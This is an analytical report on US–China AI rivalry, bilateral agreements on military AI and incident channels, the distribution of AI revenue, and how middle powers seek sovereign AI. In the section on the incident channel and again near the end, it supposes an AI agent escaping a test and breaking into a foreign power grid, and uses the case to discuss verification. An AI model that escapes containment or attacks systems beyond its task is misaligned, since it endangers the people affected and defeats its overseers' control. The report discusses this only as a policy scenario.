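The promise is hard to make believable. A leader can increase the penalty for breaking it, for instance by making it in public so that voters and allies would object. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. In the version of the table where a lone racer wins 10, a leader who breaks a promise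 of restraint gains up to 7 points, so the promise reassures a rival only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds that gain.

Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely intends to show restraint may leave office before the United States gains such power, and having it may change the next president's intentions. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible whatever a later government wanted. Most of these would need technology that does not exist yet. The more immediate options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour and changing the government's internal rules for using powerful AI.

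These measures would probably fail if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Real governments are less certain, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 percent chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and a 30 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 6 percent. If reassurance lowers the last figure from 30 to 10 percent, the combined risk falls to 2 percent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war seem like the worse option. A promise may not have to hold forever either, because China might expect to catch up.

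Patell and Guest argue that this would serve the United States' own interests, though some Americans would call it an undue concession. They reason that a war with a near-equal would badly harm the country even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Whose race it is

All these proposals assume that both countries want to be first to superhuman AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the idea of a race comes mainly from American companies and commentators. There is little evidence, he says, of a Chinese state effort to reach superhuman AI first, and Chinese policy concentrates on using AI across the economy. If American policy assumes a race, China may join one it had not planned to enter. He accepts,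 however, that a lasting advantage is plausible if AI speeds up AI research.

The two governments describe their relationship differently. President Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejects zero-sum games and the pursuit of "unilateral absolute advantage." President Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should use each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi-Trump Talks* (2026).

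Chinese officials have an obvious reason to talk this way, since a country that is behind gains from sharing and loses from controls. Their words are therefore weak evidence of what China wants. Alibaba's chief executive has called human-level AI his company's main objective, and Beijing has been willing to turn away Nvidia chips to build up its own industry. Both countries are competing in chips, models and military uses. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superhuman AI, and that claim would do the most to justify a reckless American response.

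### Agreements up to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, though neither offered a way to check it. It may hold anyway, because a nuclear power gains almost nothing from letting a machine launch its missiles and could lose everything through an error. For this one decision, a is far above 1, and each side would restrain itself whatever the other did.

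AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits that summit with moving talks on AI into a more pragmatic framework. Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

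Each government published its own account of what the leaders agreed on that visit. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same content but calls the technology "super intelligence". According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, probably because the negotiators had already discussed AI before the summit.

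Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for a military attack. A quick call from Washington to explain the accident could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. Evidence such as the agent's activity logs would make the explanation more credible, but companies may not want to give their logs to a foreign state.

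In the Chinese text, the two armed forces also promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is not specific to AI, but it would matter if an automated system caused a clash at sea.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Shared tests could help both countries lower the risk of accidents without limiting how fast either develops AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already ruled out in September any drift from dialogue towards global governance.

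### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, the day Washington's new chip rule took effect. The meeting's best-known result comes from Bessent, who said in an interview with the American channel CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

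The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not mention military operations, and Xinhua presents this as his own view, not as something the two sides agreed. The same day, both presidents issued a joint declaration with Russia's Vladimir Putin that promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

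Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

| Subject | Date | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Published by both governments | How to check it |
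| Regular AI dialogue | September 2026 | Published by both governments | Agenda and participants |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Published by both governments | What counts as an incident |
| Military crisis memorandum | September 2026 | Chinese text, as a plan | Conclusion of the memorandum |
| AI under human control | November 2026 | Chinese account, as Xi's view | Whether it covers weapons |
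| Humans in major military operations | November 2026 | Bessent's interview | "Major", "involved" and how to check it |
| Minimum guardrails | November 2026 | Trump's interview | Everything beyond the phrase |

Bessent's account may well be accurate, since leaders often agree on things that their officials don't write down. But Beijing has less reason to feel bound by an American minister's description than by its own text. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

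Much depends on what counts as human involvement. A general might approve a whole operation and let machines choose the targets, or an officer might have to confirm every strike. Even the stricter rule can become a formality, because an officer who has to confirm 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

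This understanding would also be harder to keep than the one on nuclear weapons. Waiting for human approval takes time, and an army that doesn't wait may win a battle involving drones or missiles. Both sides might therefore be tempted to cheat, and an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a human approved it. None of the agreements limits how powerful a model either country may train.

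Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Beijing is using these summits to keep talking and play for time, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more hopeful. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he argues that frequent summits become valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The AI agreements have not created such institutions. The Straits Times reports that the two sides have agreed only in principle to explore the incident channel, and the Shenzhen meeting itself seems to have served as the dialogue's November exchange.

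The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend and meet him there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement or a session of the dialogue for Miami. A shared definition of an incident, or a Chinese text that repeats Bessent's rule on military operations, would be a clearer sign of progress than another general promise of human control.

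## Who earns from AI and who falls behind

For most countries, the American and Chinese lead in AI matters more for income than for war. Companies in these countries pay foreign suppliers to use AI and hope to save more than they spend. Whether a country as a whole gains depends on what happens to its workers, who owns the companies and how much tax the government can collect.

### Following one payment

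Suppose, using invented figures, that companies in a country without its own AI developer pay foreign suppliers $1 billion a year and save $3 billion. Of those savings, $2 billion is wages the companies no longer pay, and $1 billion comes from less waste and fewer delays. Profits rise by $2 billion, but the country gains less than that if the displaced workers earn less than before. The table uses assumed tax rates of 25 percent on wages and 20 percent on profits.

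| Change per year, in $ billion | Displaced workers find no work | New jobs pay half as much | New jobs pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Wages | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| National income | 0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Part of this that goes to the treasury | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.40 |

In the worst case, the companies are $2 billion richer, the country is no richer and the treasury is $100 million poorer before it pays any unemployment benefits. If foreign shareholders own the companies, part of the profit leaves the country. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note based on a workshop, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) expect AI to erode revenue from taxes on labour and discuss a shift towards taxing capital.

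In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At that ratio, about $550 million of the $1 billion paid abroad would cover data centres and chips, both for training models and for serving customers. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, so they can earn from the same customer in several ways. OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

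Some of the money reaches countries that make hardware. Taiwan's quarterly exports of servers, processors and related parts to the United States rose almost sevenfold between early 2022 and spring 2025, and Mexico's and Vietnam's roughly doubled, according to trade data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. These figures also include some ordinary computer equipment.

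The government of the customer's country can tax very little of the $1 billion. Under most tax treaties, a foreign company owes tax on its profits only where it has a fixed place of business, and running a model in Virginia for customers in Nairobi does not create one in Kenya. Value added tax on imported services usually raises nothing from business customers, because they can deduct it. A special tax on digital sales would bring in money, but suppliers may add it to their prices, and the US government regards such taxes as discrimination against American companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

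### The revenue gap between American and Chinese developers

China hosts the only serious rivals to the American developers, but they earn far less. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much. Rhodium Group put the figure for seven Chinese companies at $10.7 billion, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). ByteDance leads with about $4 billion, while DeepSeek, the best known abroad, earns about $500 million, according to Rhodium figures reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

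The comparison is rough because it leaves out Google and the indirect profits Chinese companies make when AI brings customers to their cloud services and advertising. But a tenfold gap is too large for these omissions to explain.

In mid-July, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). Their makers struggle to turn that use into revenue because anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*, citing Epoch AI, reports that eight providers offered Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter on 16 September, some for less than Z.ai charged. Outside providers handled three-quarters of the model's use over 24 hours. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was available for 87 percent less than the official price.

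Users keep the money that developers lose. If an open model did the same work in the invented country for $300 million instead of $1 billion, national income would be $700 million higher in every column of the table.

Low income limits what Chinese developers can invest. Rhodium estimates gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, at about 65 percent for Anthropic, 45 percent for DeepSeek and 26 percent for Z.ai. It expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, against roughly $800 billion for American data centres. State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, which makes the industry less dependent on its own sales. Some of those sales are also growing quickly, with Z.ai's annualised revenue up about twentyfold between January and August.

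### Forecasts of a wider gap between countries

The most detailed forecast for the rest of the world comes from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper. They used a model of the world economy in which trade, investment and prices adjust to one another, and fed it a separate productivity gain for each region. The size of the gain depends on three things:

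gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure and preparedness × access

Exposure is the share of jobs whose tasks overlap strongly with what AI can do. It is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 if a region can get the technology freely.

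In local services such as health care and education, for example, American exposure is 0.67 and preparedness is 0.77, which multiply to 0.52. For low-income countries, the figures are 0.47 and 0.35, which multiply to 0.16. When AI makes these services 1 percent more productive in the United States, it therefore makes them only about 0.3 percent more productive in low-income countries.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
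|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains, and the gap between them grows slowly. Even in the high case, the ratio of American to low-income GDP would rise by about 2.6 percent in ten years. A poor country that grew one percentage point a year faster than the United States would offset that increase in less than three years.

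The result is worse if access is limited. In a second version, Cerutti and colleagues assume that export restrictions and political tensions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of all emerging markets except China. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries.

All these numbers depend on how much AI raises productivity. Cerutti and colleagues assume gains for the United States of 1.5 or 4.3 percent over ten years. They cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects about 0.7 percent, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose median estimate is 6.8 percent. The model leaves out unemployment and the division of gains within a country, which decided the outcome in the example above.

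The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more optimistic about growth and more worried about inequality. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over ten years, that would raise output by more than 20 percent, several times the IMF's high case for the same region. UNDP fears that the gains will go mainly to countries that already have the skills, electricity and computing power, and that poorer countries will fall behind again after decades of catching up.

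The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, forecasts that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. It also finds that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 percent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. Because that spending is so concentrated, such a market would probably enrich a small number of countries.

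Participants in a workshop described by Barhoumi and colleagues considered a more extreme future, assuming that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They expected robots to bring factories back to rich countries, which would deprive many poorer countries of the export industries they have relied on to grow. This was a planning exercise, with no estimate of how likely any of it is.

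### Measured adoption in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. These estimates are based on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for each country's access to devices and the internet, so they are least certain where few people use its software.

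A country that hosts the leading AI developers does not necessarily use AI widely. The United States ranked 24th in AI use, at 28 percent, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first at 64 percent and Singapore second at 61 percent.

World Bank researchers found that about 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in mid-2025, compared with about 5 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. These figures cover only ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's relatively high use in Africa narrows the gap a little. They also don't measure how much people use AI or how much more productive it makes them.

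### Low-income countries

The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its yearly income per person is below about $1,100. An ordinary AI subscription at $20 a month would cost more than a fifth of that. Free versions exist, but only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, and about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. UNDP reports that only about 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need.

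AI also tends to cost more to use in languages other than English, because developers usually charge by the token and a model trained mostly on English splits words in other languages into more tokens. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models split text more evenly across languages and answer better in large African languages such as Swahili, but smaller languages still have little written material to train on.

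Poor countries have few office jobs for AI to replace, which protects them for now. Those that do office work for foreign clients are more exposed. The Philippines, a lower-middle-income country, employs about 1.8 million people in call centres and similar services, whose earnings equal about 8 percent of its GDP. Madagascar, one of the world's poorest countries, has call centres that serve French companies.

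These countries could lose export income without getting any of the savings. Suppose a French insurer pays a call centre in Madagascar $100 million a year and replaces it with an AI service that costs $30 million (these figures are also invented). The insurer saves $70 million, the AI supplier earns $30 million and Madagascar loses $100 million in export income. Madagascar's government cannot tax the insurer's higher profits to help the people who lost their jobs.

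AI may do the most good in countries where skilled people are scarce, because a clinic with no specialist stands to gain more from an AI assistant than a Paris hospital does. In a 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without one. However, OpenAI helped run the study, and Kenya is better connected than most low-income countries.

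### Spreading a technology or leading it

The figures on income and adoption bear on an older dispute about what makes countries powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the technologies that mattered most were general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which could improve almost every industry. He argues that their benefits took decades to arrive and went to the country that spread the technology most widely. In his view, history contradicts many analysts' assumption that the country that dominates a new industry will collect its profits and overtake its rivals.

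Ding's main example is the period before the First World War, when German companies dominated the new chemical industry but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing. That spread depended on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers more than on a few great inventors. Later, Japan led in important parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States, which was better at training people to use computers across the economy.

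Wider adoption can outweigh a technical lead, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If country A's frontier model makes work 20 percent more productive but is used in only a tenth of the economy, output rises by 2 percent. If country B's older model makes work 15 percent more productive and is used in three-tenths of the economy, output rises by 4.5 percent. To match B without wider adoption, A would need a model that raised productivity by 45 percent, three times as much as B's. A lead of six to nine months is unlikely to produce such a difference in most kinds of work.

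On Ding's theory, China's low AI revenue may be a poor guide to its long-term power. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. Cerutti and colleagues estimate a middling gain for China because many of its workers are in manufacturing, but they concede that AI could improve robots and machines more than their measure indicates. But in a 2023 article, Ding himself found China much weaker at spreading new technologies than at producing them.

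His theory would fit AI less well if AI took over AI research, because the leader could then pull so far ahead that B's wider adoption no longer made up for its older model. American developers are betting on something like this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads the company's share prospectus as a plan that depends on AI improving AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The prospectus also reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

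That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because writing code is only one part of research and Anthropic had shares to sell. Barhoumi and colleagues report that runaway progress is not inevitable, since new ideas become harder to find and someone has to check the results. They also expect limited energy supply and work that needs a human presence to slow the economic effects, however good the models become. For now, Ding's argument fits economic power better than cyber operations, because a single intelligence agency can use a better model to great effect even if nobody else in the country uses it.

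AI also differs from Ding's historical cases in that a foreign supplier can cut off access to a hosted model, whereas nobody could switch off an American factory's machine tools from abroad. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. The high adoption rates in Singapore and the Emirates support this argument. But a country that relies on hosted models can keep that advantage only while its suppliers and their governments allow it.

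## How other governments respond

Governments without a frontier developer want to be able to keep using AI even if a foreign supplier or state objects. They call this sovereign AI, but disagree about how much of the technology they must own to have it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from a London think tank, recommends four routes: specialising in a part of the supply chain that others need, aligning with one of the two powers, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging across several suppliers. Some governments are also trying to build national models. Many combine several of these approaches. South Korea, for example, is building models, its companies make memory for AI chips, and it has joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance.

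### Building a national model

A government that owns a model and the chips to run it can keep using both whatever happens abroad. But the model soon falls behind unless the government keeps paying for new ones. South Korea's programme is a good test of what a modest budget can achieve, because the government set a target of about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models.

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry backed five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the ministry planned to spend around 200 billion won ($136 million) on chips, data and researchers for the teams, and to drop one team every six months until two remained.

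By August 2026 the Korean models were far short of the target, which was a score above 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the best Korean score as 47, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The 47 came from Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined the contest late. The ministry then eliminated Motif, although it was the team closest to the target. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the contest's 100 points, and Motif's model apparently did worse with the professional users and members of the public who tried it. Rewarding usefulness is reasonable, but here it conflicted with the ministry's own target.

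The teams had little computing power. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), the ministry promised 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to the three survivors, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. Even if each team gets 1,000, their combined compute will be less than one percent of Colossus 2's. South Korea does better on the number of models, with eight notable ones in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to ministry figures cited in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

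The ministry now plans a separate and much larger frontier project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports a public investment of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Participating companies must match the government's money. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, a more modest goal than matching the American frontier. *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (Reuters) reports that the ministry may choose a lead developer as early as February 2027 and start work in March.

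South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry will get 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and the training of specialists, according to *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (The Korea Times, 2026). *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole government's planned spending on AI, chips and data centres at about $16 billion, not including the frontier model.

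*Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links the push to fears of losing access to foreign models that help defend critical infrastructure. Those fears probably added urgency but did not start the rethink. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the ministry began consulting company experts in May, before the American order of 12 June. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung says the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April.

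Critics ask how the new project differs from the old one, and many in the industry consider the elimination rounds a failure. Ryu replies that nobody could have predicted this year's progress, and that a year ago few Korean companies were trying to build their own models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) finds the division of work between the two programmes unclear. The older contest will name its two finalists in February, at about the same time as another company could win a project with more than 20 times the original budget.

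Leicht warns that national champions tend to fail slowly. Whenever something goes wrong abroad, officials can say the national project is working on it, and cancelling the project would mean admitting they had wasted the money. The government may then protect its champion by making ministries and companies use a weaker product. South Korea has avoided the worst of this so far because it published an embarrassing score and changed course within days, although it responded by spending much more on the same goal.

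### Pooling resources

Several countries can share the cost of a model or a data centre and bargain with suppliers together. Chatham House argues that sharing works best when the partners face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce joint decisions.

Canada and Germany are trying this on a small scale. In early 2026 they launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to strengthen their AI capacity and reduce their dependence on foreign technology, according to a Canadian government statement quoted by Claw Times (2026). The alliance's first large commercial result was a merger between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, announced on 24 April. Cohere builds large general models, while Aleph Alpha focuses on small models and European languages. The German retail company Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign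 AI for the World* (2026). Both governments backed the deal. Hemmadi (2026) reports that the merged company will keep Cohere's name, Canadian headquarters and Canadian ownership.

In October Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. Cohere (2026) names the Canadian government among the new investors and Nvidia among the returning ones. It also reports that the company has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that annual recurring revenue grew 165 percent. These figures are Cohere's own, from a fundraising announcement, and they are better evidence of demand for a supplier outside the United States and China than of strong models.

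The partners also remain unequal. If Canada and Germany fell out, German ministries would again depend on a foreign supplier, though one with a German lead investor.

The EU pools resources on a much larger scale, through joint supercomputers, shared research funds and a common AI law. Its main new project is a set of AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models. In February 2025 the EU announced InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. Brookings estimates that they will receive up to €10 billion in public money, about half of it from the EU, and that this should attract at least €20 billion in private investment.

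The combined €30 billion is about $35 billion, almost exactly what Colossus 2 cost. At the same price per unit of computing power, the whole programme would buy about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Divided equally among seven sites, that is about 155,000 each, roughly twice as many as Huawei's site at Horinger. Each site would be useful for research and for running models, but none could train models on the scale that American developers are planning.

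The EU has difficulty funding AI, and its member states also compete over where to put data centres and which country's company will lead. Brookings proposes a European bond to pay for AI and considers the EU rich enough to issue it. But changes to the EU's long-term budget and its sources of revenue need the unanimous approval of member states, and repayment of its pandemic borrowing begins in 2028. Chatham House expects Europe to keep depending on American cloud companies even though public buyers will favour the EU's new computing network.

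Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, has begun hosting other companies' models and selling regional computing capacity. It still develops its own models but relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

### Making something others need

Some countries accept foreign AI models but specialise in making something the models' developers cannot do without. The Netherlands is the best example because ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. The monopoly costs the Dutch government little, since ASML's customers pay for the machines. Chatham House suggests that countries with such strengths should use them to bargain for guaranteed access to advanced models or computing power.

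The Netherlands had no such guarantee in June, and Dutch users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines would have been a poor response, because the order lasted less than three weeks and chip factories can keep using the machines they already have. A longer embargo would hurt TSMC and Nvidia, but it would also reduce the supply of chips to Europe. The Dutch government does not have sole control over exports of the machines either, because the American foreign direct product rule also covers some chipmaking equipment.

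A government that uses such leverage can also lose it. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). ASML would be much harder to replace, but a Dutch embargo would give the United States the same reason to try.

A country can also lose its speciality when a foreign company buys the firm behind it. Google bought the London company DeepMind for about $500 million in 2014. Chatham House considers the purchase a major strategic loss for Britain and recommends laws that let governments block such takeovers.

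Japan is trying to specialise in AI for robots and factories. Noetra, a company with 44 investors, is developing the models with help from Sony, Honda, SoftBank and others. Japanese manufacturers have decades of data from their machines, which they can use to help train a shared model without sending the raw data outside the factory. However, Brookings reports that China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. Brookings therefore advises Japan and its partners to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers may reject a Chinese controller regardless of price.

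Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, nearly three times as many as South Korea's frontier project. Because Nvidia is an American company, Washington could still slow Noetra down by refusing export licences.

### Aligning with one power

Chatham House presents alignment with the US or China as a reasonable choice for countries with serious security threats, limited technical capacity or a close relationship with either power. These countries get advanced technology quickly and avoid most of the cost of developing it. But they have fewer options if their partner's priorities change, and they may lose access to the other power's technology and markets.

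The United Arab Emirates negotiated one of the best versions of this bargain in its 2025 deal with Washington. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi could hold about 2.7 million advanced chips, but the licence G42 received in November 2025 covered only 1 to 3 percent of that, depending on whether each licensed GB300 counts as one processor or two. The Emirates had therefore promised a lot in advance for chips that Washington could deliver slowly.

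Alignment has helped the Emirates gain computing power and adopt AI, and they lead the world in adoption. It did not protect them from the June order, which made no exception for close partners. Chatham House advises aligned countries to put guarantees and the conditions for suspending them in writing, and to keep enough experts of their own to evaluate foreign systems and switch if necessary. A poorer country that aligned on standard commercial terms would be just as dependent but would not get a campus like the one in the Emirates.

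### Hedging

A government hedges when it keeps ties to both powers, or to several suppliers, so that no single one can cut off its access to AI. It might use an American cloud service for ordinary work, adapt a Chinese open-weight model to the local language, and run the most sensitive systems on its own machines.

The value of a second supplier depends on whether the same event could cut off both. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of cutting off a country in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25 percent. If both suppliers are American, one decision in Washington could cut off both, so the chance stays close to 5 percent. A government that has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is well protected against high prices but not against an export order. It gains more from a downloaded model and the chips to run it than from another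 American contract.

Hedging takes skill because engineers have to make systems from different suppliers work together, and officials have to write contracts that keep data and software portable. Chatham House therefore recommends hedging mainly for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the experts, can afford the extra cost and do not face a threat that would force them to choose a side.

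Singapore has focused on training AI specialists and using AI in finance and city planning, with Amazon Web Services as a partner. But its openness to business from both the US and China has attracted suspicion, and it is one of five countries covered by the new US licence requirement for advanced chips.

India, with a larger home market, hedges by working with American companies, belonging to BRICS and funding its own models. Chatham House puts India's national AI strategy at $1.25 billion, which has to cover public–private partnerships, domestic models and wider access outside the big cities. That is about a third of what South Korea plans to spend on one frontier project.

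Washington may make hedging harder. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that calls the Pax Silica declaration a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target is a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But China is not named in the draft, so it could also apply to a purely European or Asian project. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

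### The swing-state argument

Some scholars think countries between the two powers can gain influence as well as protection. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls these countries "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with enough technical skill to matter and enough freedom to work with both sides. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

An AI model's answers depend on billions of parameters, and even its developer cannot fully explain them. Developers also have commercial and security reasons to keep details secret. Governments therefore rely on tests, audits and certificates, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without always knowing why a drug works. Since the United States and China do not trust each other's assurances, a third country with respected testing institutions could check claims for both. Tran argues that such a country can also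 delay commitments, align with different powers on different subjects, and translate between their rules.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing discussed in September could offer such a role. If an American company's AI agent accidentally carried out a cyberattack, a laboratory in Singapore could examine the activity logs and tell Beijing whether the American explanation was true, so the company would not have to hand the logs to the Chinese state.

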